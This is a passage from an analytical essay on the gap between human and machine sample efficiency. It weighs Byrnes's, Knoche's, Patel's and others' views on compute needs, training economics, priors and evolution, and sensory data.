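Legg also expected neuroscience to narrow the search. The brain appears to use a form of temporal difference learning, in which a learner corrects each prediction of reward using the next one, without waiting for the final result. Many people had told Legg that reinforcement learning was irrelevant, but he took this finding as a good hint that it belonged in a working design. He was less hopeful about what neuroscience could reveal about the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because researchers had limited means of observing it working. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years.

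Deep learning advanced enormously in those ten years, but mostly through techniques other than those Legg listed. This is roughly what one would expect if computing trends help to predict that some method will work but are little help in predicting which one. The forecast could therefore be right about progress in general but wrong about human-like learning. When a reader objected that Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind, strongly disagreed with Legg's estimates, Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Tenenbaum later co-wrote the Frostbite paper with Lake and Ullman.

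### How the hardware forecast turned out

Moravec predicted that 100 million MIPS would arrive in home computers before 2030. A graphics card is the natural test, since gamers buy it to draw images and researchers use it to train neural networks, because it does thousands of calculations at once. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* gives the speed of Nvidia's top gaming card as 104.8 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* supports that figure: 21,760 processing units, each doing two operations per cycle at 2.41 billion cycles a second, make 104.9 trillion.

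| | Moravec's figure for a brain | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 trillion instructions a second | 105 trillion operations a second |
| Memory | 100 trillion bytes | 32 billion bytes |
| Price | $1,000 in 1998, about $2,000 in 2025 money | $1,999 at launch in 2025 |

This forecast, made 27 years ahead, was very good on speed and price. Legg's was fairly good too. The RTX 5090 does only a tenth of a petaflop (100 trillion operations a second) in ordinary arithmetic, but Nvidia advertises more than 3,000 trillion operations a second in the low-precision arithmetic that suits neural networks.

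The match is inexact because Moravec had in mind a general-purpose computer, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it can apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that the brain uses few of its connections at any moment, and that graphics cards handle such sparse activity much less efficiently. The same card has also become more expensive. By autumn 2026 it cost at least $5,000 because AI companies were buying up the components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise in graphics card prices over three months. The AI boom is therefore making independent experiments more expensive, at least for now.

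The card falls much further short on memory. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which is about 3,000 times what the card holds. If memory doubled every two years, closing that gap would take 23 years. Ordinary disks can hold that much today, but reading through them takes hours, and Moravec thought a computer working at human speed should be able to go through its whole memory in about a second.

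By Moravec's standard, then, individual researchers can afford enough speed but nowhere near enough memory. Byrnes thinks Moravec's memory figure is far too high. He supposes that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information found in a language model, such as vocabulary and facts, and estimates from the size of such models that this would fit into 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then hold 100 billion bits, or a little over 10 billion bytes. Storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would give nearly the same total.

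That would be only a thousandth of a bit per synapse, which Byrnes attributes to the brain's structure. A computer can store a fact once and fetch it whenever a calculation needs it. The brain calculates with the same synapses it uses for storage, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, for example, each small patch probably has to learn to detect edges separately.

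Byrnes later raised his limit to about 100 billion bytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. The card's 32 billion bytes fall between the two estimates. More importantly, he conceded that he had confused the information a brain ends up with with the capacity it needs to learn. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of possibilities, nearly all of them false, in case evidence builds up for one. A trained system might therefore fit on a gaming card even if training it required much more memory. For this reason, Jacob Cannell, who read a draft of the post, thinks training would take about 1,000 cards.

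Moravec's figure is for running a brain, but a researcher looking for a learning method also has to give the system time to learn. A human brain takes about twenty years to grow up, which at 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 6 × 10²² operations. A single experiment of that size would take twenty years on one card, or a week on about 1,000 cards. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight data-centre chips for under $10 an hour, so if each chip did the work of one brain, the experiment would cost around $200,000. A start-up could pay for one such experiment, but three hundred would cost $60 million.

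Most experiments could be much smaller. A method that learned a new game in two hours could demonstrate this with only two hours on the card. But the human Frostbite players brought years of experience to the game, and a system starting from nothing might look unimpressive until it had gained something equivalent. How much of the computing individual researchers can already afford therefore depends on whether a good method would look promising early.

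### A brain-like learner on a gaming card

Byrnes expects that a single gaming card will be enough to train and run human-level AI. He estimates the speed required differently from Moravec. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and each passes on a signal between once a second and once every ten seconds. If each signal counts as one arithmetic operation, the total is 10 to 100 trillion operations a second, which is again about what one card can do.

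The assumption of one operation per signal is debatable. Joe Carlsmith's report, which Byrnes starts from, allows up to 100 operations per signal and up to ten times as many synapses, so its upper limit is a thousand times higher. Byrnes prefers the low end because a program wouldn't have to imitate neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which gives the same answer thousands of times more slowly. He suspects that a sensible program could reduce the computing by another factor of about 100, but acknowledges that he gives no justification for that number.

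In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) predicts that such a system could learn from scratch with a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That would be about 2 × 10²² operations, which would take one card six years in ordinary arithmetic, or about ten weeks if low-precision arithmetic is good enough and the card sustains its advertised speed. Byrnes expects that researchers in practice would use at least ten data-centre chips and that a training run would take perhaps a couple of weeks.

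Once a brain-like method does anything that makes people take it seriously as a route to AGI, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Ten researchers could do 30 person-years of work in three years. He says the forecast *AI 2027* envisages millions of person-years of research to make the same progress with language models. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in finding the method and developing it to the point where anyone would notice it.

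Byrnes has two main reasons. Language models became useful quickly because they imitate what people have written, but he thinks this also limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. He thinks any flaw that would stop such a system from becoming superintelligent would already have stopped it from reaching human level. After it reached that level, developers could improve it simply by making it larger and faster or running many copies. They could also draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become useful once someone understood the general principle.

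The writer of the first long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this, expecting a weak version of the method, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, to run on a large cluster well before anyone can train it on a gaming card. Developers could also combine that early version with language models, which would make progress more gradual. The commenter estimates that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more computing to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best human. The objection seems right about the order of events, since researchers usually get something working before they make it efficient. If so, the first success is more likely to come from someone with a data centre, even if thousands of people could repeat it a few years later.

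### Simple once somebody has found it

Byrnes's numbers reflect his belief that AI techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them. He expects the missing method to be a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units with much the same layered structure, and he regards it as essentially one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design that had evolved on the African savannah.

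The genome sets a rough upper limit on how complicated that design can be. As Moravec noted, human DNA holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify how 100 billion neurons should connect. Most of the detail must therefore come from growth and learning that follow fairly general rules. The limit is loose, because a few billion bits is several hundred megabytes, which is a very long program, and the genome also has to cover the rest of the body and whatever knowledge evolution built into the brain.

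Techniques in machine learning offer more direct support. One is attention, which lets a language model use the relevant earlier words to predict the next one. According to Byrnes, researchers at first combined it with several other components, and the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* showed that they could leave the others out. The commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* agrees that much of what makes modern language models work would fit into a 30-page guide, but adds that it took many years of research to discover.

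A short method might still be hard to find, even though it would be easy to copy and cheap to try. There are about 10³⁰¹ different programs of 1,000 bits, and no computer could test more than a negligible fraction of them. Trial and error works only when researchers already have a good idea of where to look. Cheap computing helps them test ideas but not come up with them, which is why Legg put so much value on hints from the brain.

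### Why nobody has found it yet

Neuroscientists and AI researchers have been looking for the brain's learning method for decades, and whoever found it could expect enormous rewards. If the method were simple and ran on a gaming graphics card, one might expect someone to have found it by now.

Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely appear many years later than they could have, but he gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also mentions the statistical theory of cause and effect, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. He says there are dozens of theories of what the cortex's six or so layers do, and they all disagree. A correct and complete theory could be turned into a program with the cortex's abilities, but the simulations based on these theories are so far only toys.

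Byrnes adds that a method that takes a long time to find may still be simple, since many mathematical proofs were hard to find but look elegant in hindsight. He expects language models to help researchers find the next learning method only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do. If he is wrong and the models do much of the research, the search will depend on computing that belongs to the largest AI companies.

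Moravec's history suggests instead that most of those decades hardly count. If the amount of computing that a fixed budget buys doubles every two years, the latest two years account for half of all the computing that budget has ever bought. A search that depends on large experiments has therefore only just begun, however old the ideas are. This argument is weaker for neuroscience, because the difficulty Legg described was that researchers couldn't observe the cortex properly, which cheaper graphics cards don't solve.

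Even for AI, it matters who could afford the experiments. Legg mentioned in 2009 that a personal computer with two good graphics cards could do about 10 trillion operations a second. Ten such computers would have matched Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, at a price that many university groups could have paid. If speed was the main obstacle, well-equipped laboratories overcame it about 17 years ago, and individual researchers only a few years ago. The failure to find a method is therefore some evidence that cheap processing isn't enough. That evidence is weaker if training needs as much memory as Moravec thought, because even the laboratories of 2009 had thousands of times too little.

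## The view that known methods will suffice, or that human-like learning is not needed

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, argues in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that AGI rests on three things that already exist: transformers (the network design behind today's language models), large-scale pretraining, and reasoning. Others think it hardly matters whether AI ever learns as people do, because a company can train a model once, at great expense, and sell its work to everybody.

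These claims need different evidence. Anyone who says known methods will close the gap between machine and human learning should be able to name those methods and estimate how much each would contribute. The claim that the gap doesn't matter depends on costs and what jobs consist of, and it could be true even if the gap never closes.

### Breaking the gap into parts

Knoche made a detailed case that known methods will suffice in a 2026 essay. He argues that several differences between people and AI systems combine to produce the gap, and that researchers already have a rough idea of how to deal with most of them.

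One problem with comparisons between human and machine learning is that the two start from different points. People who learn to drive have already spent almost two decades seeing, moving about and dealing with other people, but the most striking comparisons are with a network whose parameters start out random. Knoche estimates that by age 12 a child's eyes alone have delivered more information than a frontier model's training text contains. It would be fairer to compare people with a network that already has broad training.

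Language models also lack a separate world model for simulating attempts. Their reinforcement learning uses only actual attempts, whereas some game-playing programs also learn from simulated ones and so need much less real play. AI companies have had little reason to copy this approach because they concentrate on code and mathematics, where real attempts take few resources.

Developers have also made little effort to reuse data. While new text was plentiful, adding more of it was usually cheaper than training on the same pages again or generating new material from them.

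Finally, the networks are smaller than brains, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given level of skill. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models. The difference is far greater in cars, and Knoche suspects that the car's computer is what limits self-driving systems. Tesla's has 16 billion bytes of memory, enough for 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. If a synapse does about the same work as a parameter, which nobody knows, a network that small needs an enormous amount of driving to make up for its size. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its software. Both companies already train their systems in learned simulators, so a missing world model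 can't be what holds them back.

Knoche doubts that a better rule for adjusting parameters is the key to human-like learning. Researchers have spent a decade trying to improve on Adam, the standard rule, with modest success. Whatever rule the brain uses has to work with slow, noisy cells that can signal only to their neighbours, limits that computer chips don't have.

Most of his remedies, such as simulated practice, repeated training on old text and larger networks, save data by using more computing for each real example. He concludes that the gap doesn't support Byrnes's expectation that a gaming card will be enough to train AGI, and thinks training it will probably take at least a thousand times more computing. But he also sees no reason for the long wait Bouchard expects, since the remaining work is mostly combining and scaling up existing methods.

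The weak point of this argument is its arithmetic. Closing a hundred-thousandfold gap would take five remedies that each saved a factor of ten, with no overlap between them. They probably do overlap, since a network that starts with a good understanding of the world has less to gain from rehearsal. Knoche also says that researchers still lack a few ideas, especially about how to train a world model so that what it learns carries over to new situations. That is close to what Sutskever calls the fundamental problem, so part of the disagreement is about how big an idea must be to count as a new method.

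### Byrnes's objections

In a comment on the essay, Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data, and he proposed a fairer test. Any general learning method that researchers know about would get the equivalent of 18 years in simulated worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes said no existing method would produce a competent driver this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of the much harder approach that Waymo and Tesla took.

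This is a better argument than the usual comparison because it gives the machine a head start too. Knoche answered that such a system might be too big for a car's computer. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving round the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is far more than any learner spends at the wheel but only a sixth of the time an 18-year-old has been awake. Nobody has run either experiment, so the only evidence is that nobody has succeeded, and that is weaker evidence if trying would be very expensive.

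Byrnes's second objection is that rehearsal should count as experience. AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could play the other 39,999,900 "in its head", he would find this interesting but would still consider the 40 million total relevant. A person who replays a memory or plays chess mentally has mostly stopped paying attention to the outside world, so the replay replaces new experience rather than adding to it. Methods that reuse data make a system more efficient, which is useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but they don't make the system any more like a person.

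Sleep is an exception, because the brain replays memories then without missing new experiences. But eight hours of replay at normal speed would add only 50% to the experience of a 16-hour day. To multiply a day's experience by a thousand, the replay would have to run about 2,000 times faster than real time. One commenter suggested that people might run fast simulations without being aware of them, which Byrnes finds implausible.

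Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters, which would explain the brain's efficiency and why nobody has built AGI yet. He rejects the idea because brains keep learning, plan with a world model and, in his view, never learn by direct imitation as a model does in pretraining. Cortical circuits also don't look like transformer layers.

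Byrnes adds that his main reason for expecting AGI to need little computing has always been his estimate of how much computing the brain does, not sample efficiency. So even if all of Knoche's remedies need a lot of computing, Byrnes can reply that the brain manages without it, and that researchers have so far found only the remedies that need it. Which of them is right depends on how much computing the brain does, and estimates of that are uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more.

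### Spreading the cost of training

Knoche doesn't think AI has to match people to replace them at work. Even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, he expects automation to proceed quickly, because running another copy of a trained model takes only computing power.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Train once, deploy many*, turned this advantage into a formula. If $T$ is the computing that goes into training a model and $I$ is the computing that runs copies of it, then output is proportional to

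$$I \cdot T^{c}$$

Twice as many copies of a model do twice as much work, and better training makes each copy more productive, by an amount that depends on $c$. One estimate is that $c$ is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. In that case, doubling the computing used both for training and for running copies would multiply output by four. This relationship holds only over a limited range, but human workers have no similar advantage, since each of them has to learn separately. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while a running copy needs a few dozen.

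Recent prices make it possible to work through an example. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks for AI, and most of the prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 a task. The computing costs more. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts at each task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480. If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. (Mechanize sells training environments, and its essay argues that buyers should spend more on them.)

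Suppose a developer trains a model to process expense claims, and that this takes 5,000 tasks at $2,000 each. The tasks cost $10 million, the computing costs $12 million, and accurate copies of ten office applications for the model to practise on cost $3 million, at $300,000 each. The total is $25 million. Suppose also that teaching a person the same skill costs $5,000 in wages and a trainer's time. The number of tasks and the cost of teaching a person are invented, but the other figures are within the ranges that people in the industry report.

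| Workers who need the skill | Cost of teaching all of them | Cost of training one model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $250,000 | $25 million |
| 5,000 | $25 million | $25 million |
| 1 million | $5 billion | $25 million |

Training the model costs 5,000 times as much as teaching one person, but if a million people need the skill, that comes to $25 for each of them. The model's advantage grows if it also does the work for less. Suppose each worker is paid $15,000 a year for time spent on claims, and the model does the same work for $5,000. That saves $10,000 a year per worker, so with more than 2,500 workers, one year's savings exceed the developer's $25 million training cost.

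A model that needed only a hundredth as many tasks, and could practise on the real applications, would cost $220,000 to train, the same as teaching 44 workers. Human-like learning would therefore add little to the profit from very common skills. It would mainly be valuable for the huge number of skills that only a few dozen or a few hundred people use.

### Where the sums stop working

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel acknowledges that AI companies' revenue suggests common tasks are worth a great deal. But many jobs regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data. Patel includes software engineering among these jobs, although people often expect it to be the first job to be automated. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

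Private knowledge is harder to pay for in this way. Much of what new employees learn in their first months is useful only to one employer, such as which customers need careful handling or why the last attempt at a project failed. A developer can't share the cost of teaching this among customers, and usually never sees the information. In his earlier post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Knoche imagines companies paying for their own version of a model that keeps learning from their code, documents and internal messages. This might be worth buying, since a senior engineer can cost over $200,000 a year. But providers keep prices down by running many customers' requests through the same parameters at once, and they would lose much of that saving if every customer had different parameters.

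Some jobs also change faster than developers retrain their models. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. If the rules for expense claims changed every January and retraining a model took nine months, the new model would have three months to earn back its cost before the next change. A user could give the model the new rules to read, so the difficulty is greatest for changes that nobody has written down.

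### The bet on general skill

All of this assumes that a developer pays for each skill separately, which the leading AI laboratories hope to avoid. According to Patel's June 2026 article *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, they plan to train models on millions of tasks that a computer can check, in thousands of simulated settings. The models should then develop general abilities, such as working on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. Such a model could learn a rare or private skill within a session, and the cost of its general ability would still be spread over every user.

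People who think known methods will suffice point out that many supposedly fundamental problems in language processing disappeared once developers trained large enough models. They expect poor sample efficiency and the lack of continual learning to disappear in the same way. Some hope that a long enough session could hold everything an employee learns in six months.

The plan is expensive but within reach. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. By Mechanize's estimate, the computing for them would cost another $1.2 billion to $12 billion.

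Patel objects that developers must be able not only to check a task but also to repeat it cheaply, thousands of times, from exactly the same starting point. They need this because the model learns from the differences between its successful and failed attempts at the same task. Some of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If the attempts started from different situations, a success might only mean that the model had been given an easier one.

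Programming suits this method very well, because a developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same software project. Patel says models had improved much more slowly at computer use, which means operating websites and applications made for people, even though it is easy to check results such as whether the right item was ordered from a shop. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data, but thinks people underrate how hard it is to repeat these tasks many times. A thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon already blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

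Developers therefore buy imitation websites. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that each usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many imitations have too many errors to be useful. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once models could build accurate copies themselves.

Models have since improved at computer use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 computer-use test, with tasks taking about 40 minutes each. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes per task. This fits Patel's view that computer use was a solvable case, but it doesn't help with work that can't be repeated for training. A company can't fight the same court case 64 times to find out which argument won it. Elections and new businesses can't be repeated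 this way either, and the results may take years to arrive. To become good at such work, a model must either learn from very few examples or apply skills it learned elsewhere.

Whether skills carry over that well is an open question, as Patel says. One founder of a training company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer to other abilities as well as some other tasks do. Patel also cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse on material longer than they trained on. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It seems weak evidence, because a model could have trouble with length and still transfer skills between subjects.

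Tests on varied paid work are more informative. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* tracks how often AI completes freelance projects, from architecture to animation, at least as well as a paid professional. The highest rate rose from 2.5% to about 16% in under eight months. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that the agents are worst at hands-on use of professional software, as Patel's argument would predict.

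Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two models averaged 65% of the available marks. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The rapid improvement on freelance projects could come from growing general skill or simply from training on more kinds of work. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the companies don't publish lists of the tasks they train on.

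Patel thinks the laboratories are neglecting their best source of training. Patel estimates that 30% to 50% of their computing goes to serving users, whose work shows what real organisations need and where the models go wrong. Almost none of this experience changes the models' parameters, and Patel compares the models to a brilliant graduate student who is given more and more classroom exercises but never allowed to take an internship.

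## How much of people's head start comes from evolution and earlier experience

An adult playing an unfamiliar video game already knows a lot about ladders, monsters and falling. Researchers call what a learner knows or assumes before seeing the data for a task a prior, and a good prior can replace a lot of data. Suppose 1,024 different rules could govern a game, and each observation rules out half of those that remain. A learner starting with all 1,024 needs ten observations to identify the right rule, while one whose experience has already narrowed the list to eight needs three.

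If priors explain most of the human advantage, AI systems may mainly lack knowledge, which developers can already give a network by pretraining it. If people would still learn much faster than a machine with the same knowledge, the difference lies in how they learn.

### A game with the clues removed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure how much such knowledge helps players by keeping them from using it. They built a browser game in which the player climbs platforms and ladders, picks up a key and reaches a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players got no instructions. The researchers then made versions that hid or changed some of the clues, and paid a new group of 120 people to play each one.

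| What changed | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background patterns hid which surfaces were solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background patterns, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
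| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Knowing about keys and spikes helped players, but two very general expectations mattered more: that anything that stands out from its background is worth visiting, and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies show signs of both early. They treat objects as connected wholes at two months and group things by similarity by three to five months, while they recognize particular objects quickly at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the earlier children acquire a piece of knowledge, the more it matters in the game. But they ranked only four kinds of knowledge, and a random order would fit that pattern about one time in twelve.

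When every visual clue was hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Many others gave up, so the 20-minute average probably understates the difficulty.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of 2018, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. The program used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for curiosity. It needed about four million actions whether or not the pictures made sense, and hiding the objects or the solid surfaces made no significant difference. It slowed down only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, needing nearly twice as many actions. The researchers attribute this to the program's convolutional network, which detects the same patterns all over the image and so has a built-in assumption that things that work alike look alike.

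People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions. When the pictures no longer made sense, they needed 6,500, about twice as many, but the program needed about 600 times as many as that. In the larger game, hiding every visual clue slowed people by a factor of 11. If the same factor applied to the smaller game, people would need 33,000 actions, and the program needed 120 times as many.

Some of that remainder is knowledge too, because the players still knew that things fall and that arrow keys move the character. When the researchers reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

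A reader of Knoche's essay pointed to the opposite experiment, in which a program given knowledge of objects, physics and other characters' goals learned Atari-style games almost as quickly as people do. For simple games, this knowledge might explain most of the gap in learning speed between people and programs. But people had to write it into the program, whereas children get it without anyone writing it in.

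### What would fit in a genome

The head start could instead come from evolution. Patel objects in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but the correct figure is 750 megabytes. DNA has four letters, so each of the genome's 3 billion base pairs holds two bits. The smaller size strengthens Patel's argument. Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up nearly 7,000 times as much space as the genome.

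Moravec had noted that the genome is also too small to list the brain's connections, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador worked out by how much. As Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, explains, it takes about 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 100 billion. A list of the targets of all the brain's connections would therefore need

$$10^{14} \times \log_2(10^{11}) \approx 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits},$$

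about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A tiny worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, so its genome could list every one. The human genome can hold only rules for growing a brain.

Inherited wiring rules can still pass on a lot of behaviour. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning, and that innate wiring also helps animals learn quickly. For example, young rats start to form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest, but the map's contents depend on where they are. He therefore thinks that training a network has to supply what animals get from evolution as well as what they learn in a lifetime, and evolution drew on the experience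 of quadrillions of animals.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small "genome" can pass on a skill. They trained a small network, the "genome", to generate the weights of a larger one, then checked how well the larger one recognised images before any training of its own. On handwritten digits, with the weights compressed 322-fold, it got 94% right, compared with 98% for an ordinary network after full training. On photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, with the weights compressed 92-fold, it got 76% right, compared with 89%.

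After that, however, the photograph network learned no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same score, so it had a head start rather than a better way of learning. The skill with digits also didn't help a network learn to recognise clothes. Something more basic did carry over, because a new network given only the first two layers of the photograph network learned to read house numbers faster, and the compressed layers worked better than an exact copy. These compressions are far milder than the 600,000-fold one that the human genome would need.

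People are therefore more likely to inherit general equipment, such as wiring plans and learning rules, than detailed knowledge. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience that includes both innate priors and the mechanisms for learning. If people do inherit a learning rule that evolution found, the appeal to evolution supports those who think AI lacks a learning method that people have.

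Patel suspects that evolution mostly found good settings and good loss functions (ways of scoring errors). Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, discusses a version of this idea in Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He thinks the brain's ability to learn comes more from its reward functions than from its architecture. Pretraining gives a language model only one objective, but a child has hunger, pain, curiosity and a wish for attention, which may steer it towards whatever is most worth learning at the time.

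Simple rewards should take up little room in a genome. Abstract ones are harder to explain, because the body has no sensor for embarrassment like the tongue's sensor for sugar. Marblestone thinks the question of how the genome specifies such rewards is the same as the question of how the brain learns so much from so little.

The best evidence that better rewards help comes from games in which points are rare. DeepMind's Agent57, which rewarded itself for reaching new situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games, including some on which most earlier programs had done poorly. But it needed far more practice than a person does to reach those scores. Knoche expects a curiosity reward to be fairly easy to rediscover, but thinks that copying the other human rewards would need some substitute for evolution's long search.

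### How much the senses deliver

A child also gathers years of experience before meeting most of the tasks on which researchers compare people with machines. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, estimated the amount in lecture slides from 2024. He took two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, and 16,000 waking hours by the age of four:

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \times 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes},$$

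or 1.15 petabytes. A language model's training text, at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, came to 20 terabytes, so the child had received 57 times as much.

Knoche revised both sides. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas suggest that a fibre carries about 10 *bits* a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so Knoche counts the second as adding only 20%. For the text he uses 40 trillion tokens, the size of the largest published collections, and counts 4 bits for each, because much of any text is predictable. A child of 12 has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

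$$\frac{10^{6} \times 10 \times 1.2 \times 2 \times 10^{8}}{4 \times 10^{13} \times 4} = \frac{2.4 \times 10^{15}}{1.6 \times 10^{14}} = 15.$$

By this estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered 15 times as much information as the text contains. Counting the text at its full storage size would reduce the ratio to about four.

Patel's estimate is much lower, at tens or hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person senses before adulthood. At 4 bits per token, Knoche's figure for vision alone is equivalent to 600 trillion tokens. The estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, presumably because so much of what reaches the eye is repetition. For example, a person who spends an hour in the same bedroom takes in many bits but learns little from them.

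Blind people provide a better test than either calculation. Patel and Byrnes point out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than the 200 million tokens assumed for a hearing person. But signing is also language, and Patel gives no figure for how much of it a deaf person sees.

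Estimates differ on how much sensory data a blind person misses. Byrnes believes, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of what the senses send to the brain. If so, by Knoche's way of counting, a blind 12-year-old has received less than a sixth as much information as the text corpus contains. Knoche guesses that the other senses together carry about as much as the eyes, in which case blindness only halves the total.

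It is hard to argue that people learn quickly because they see so much. Experience of the physical world could still be essential, because a child can learn by touch that objects are solid, fall when dropped and stay where someone put them. Learning this might take far less data than vision supplies.

### Training on what children see

Researchers can test how much can be learned from a child's experience by training networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and two colleagues used 60 hours of video from one child. They trained a network to give similar internal codes to still frames and the words spoken at the time. It learned to match words with pictures, including pictures of objects it had never seen. Vong and Lake's *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to three children, using automatic transcription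 to get seven times as much data. The method worked again, although its accuracy varied from child to child.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, equal to about seven months of one child's waking life. In the main test, which covered 60 common objects, a model had to pick which of four pictures matched a word. The best model scored 81.6%, compared with 25% for guessing, but the part that processed images had been trained on 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Models whose image processing was trained only on the children's video did far worse.

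The models also depended on people talking about things in view. Google's Gemini model classified only 10% of the frames as meeting this condition, and checks by people suggest the figure is about 16%. Training the best model on only the frames Gemini chose raised its score to 88.8%. A child has no such filter and has to work out what people mean from clues such as where they are looking.

Simple association seems to be enough for learning the names of things if the learner can already see well and can tell what people are talking about. This is good evidence that prior knowledge matters, but it doesn't explain how children learn to see. A person who looked at one picture a second for 16 hours a day would need 80 years to see 1.7 billion pictures.

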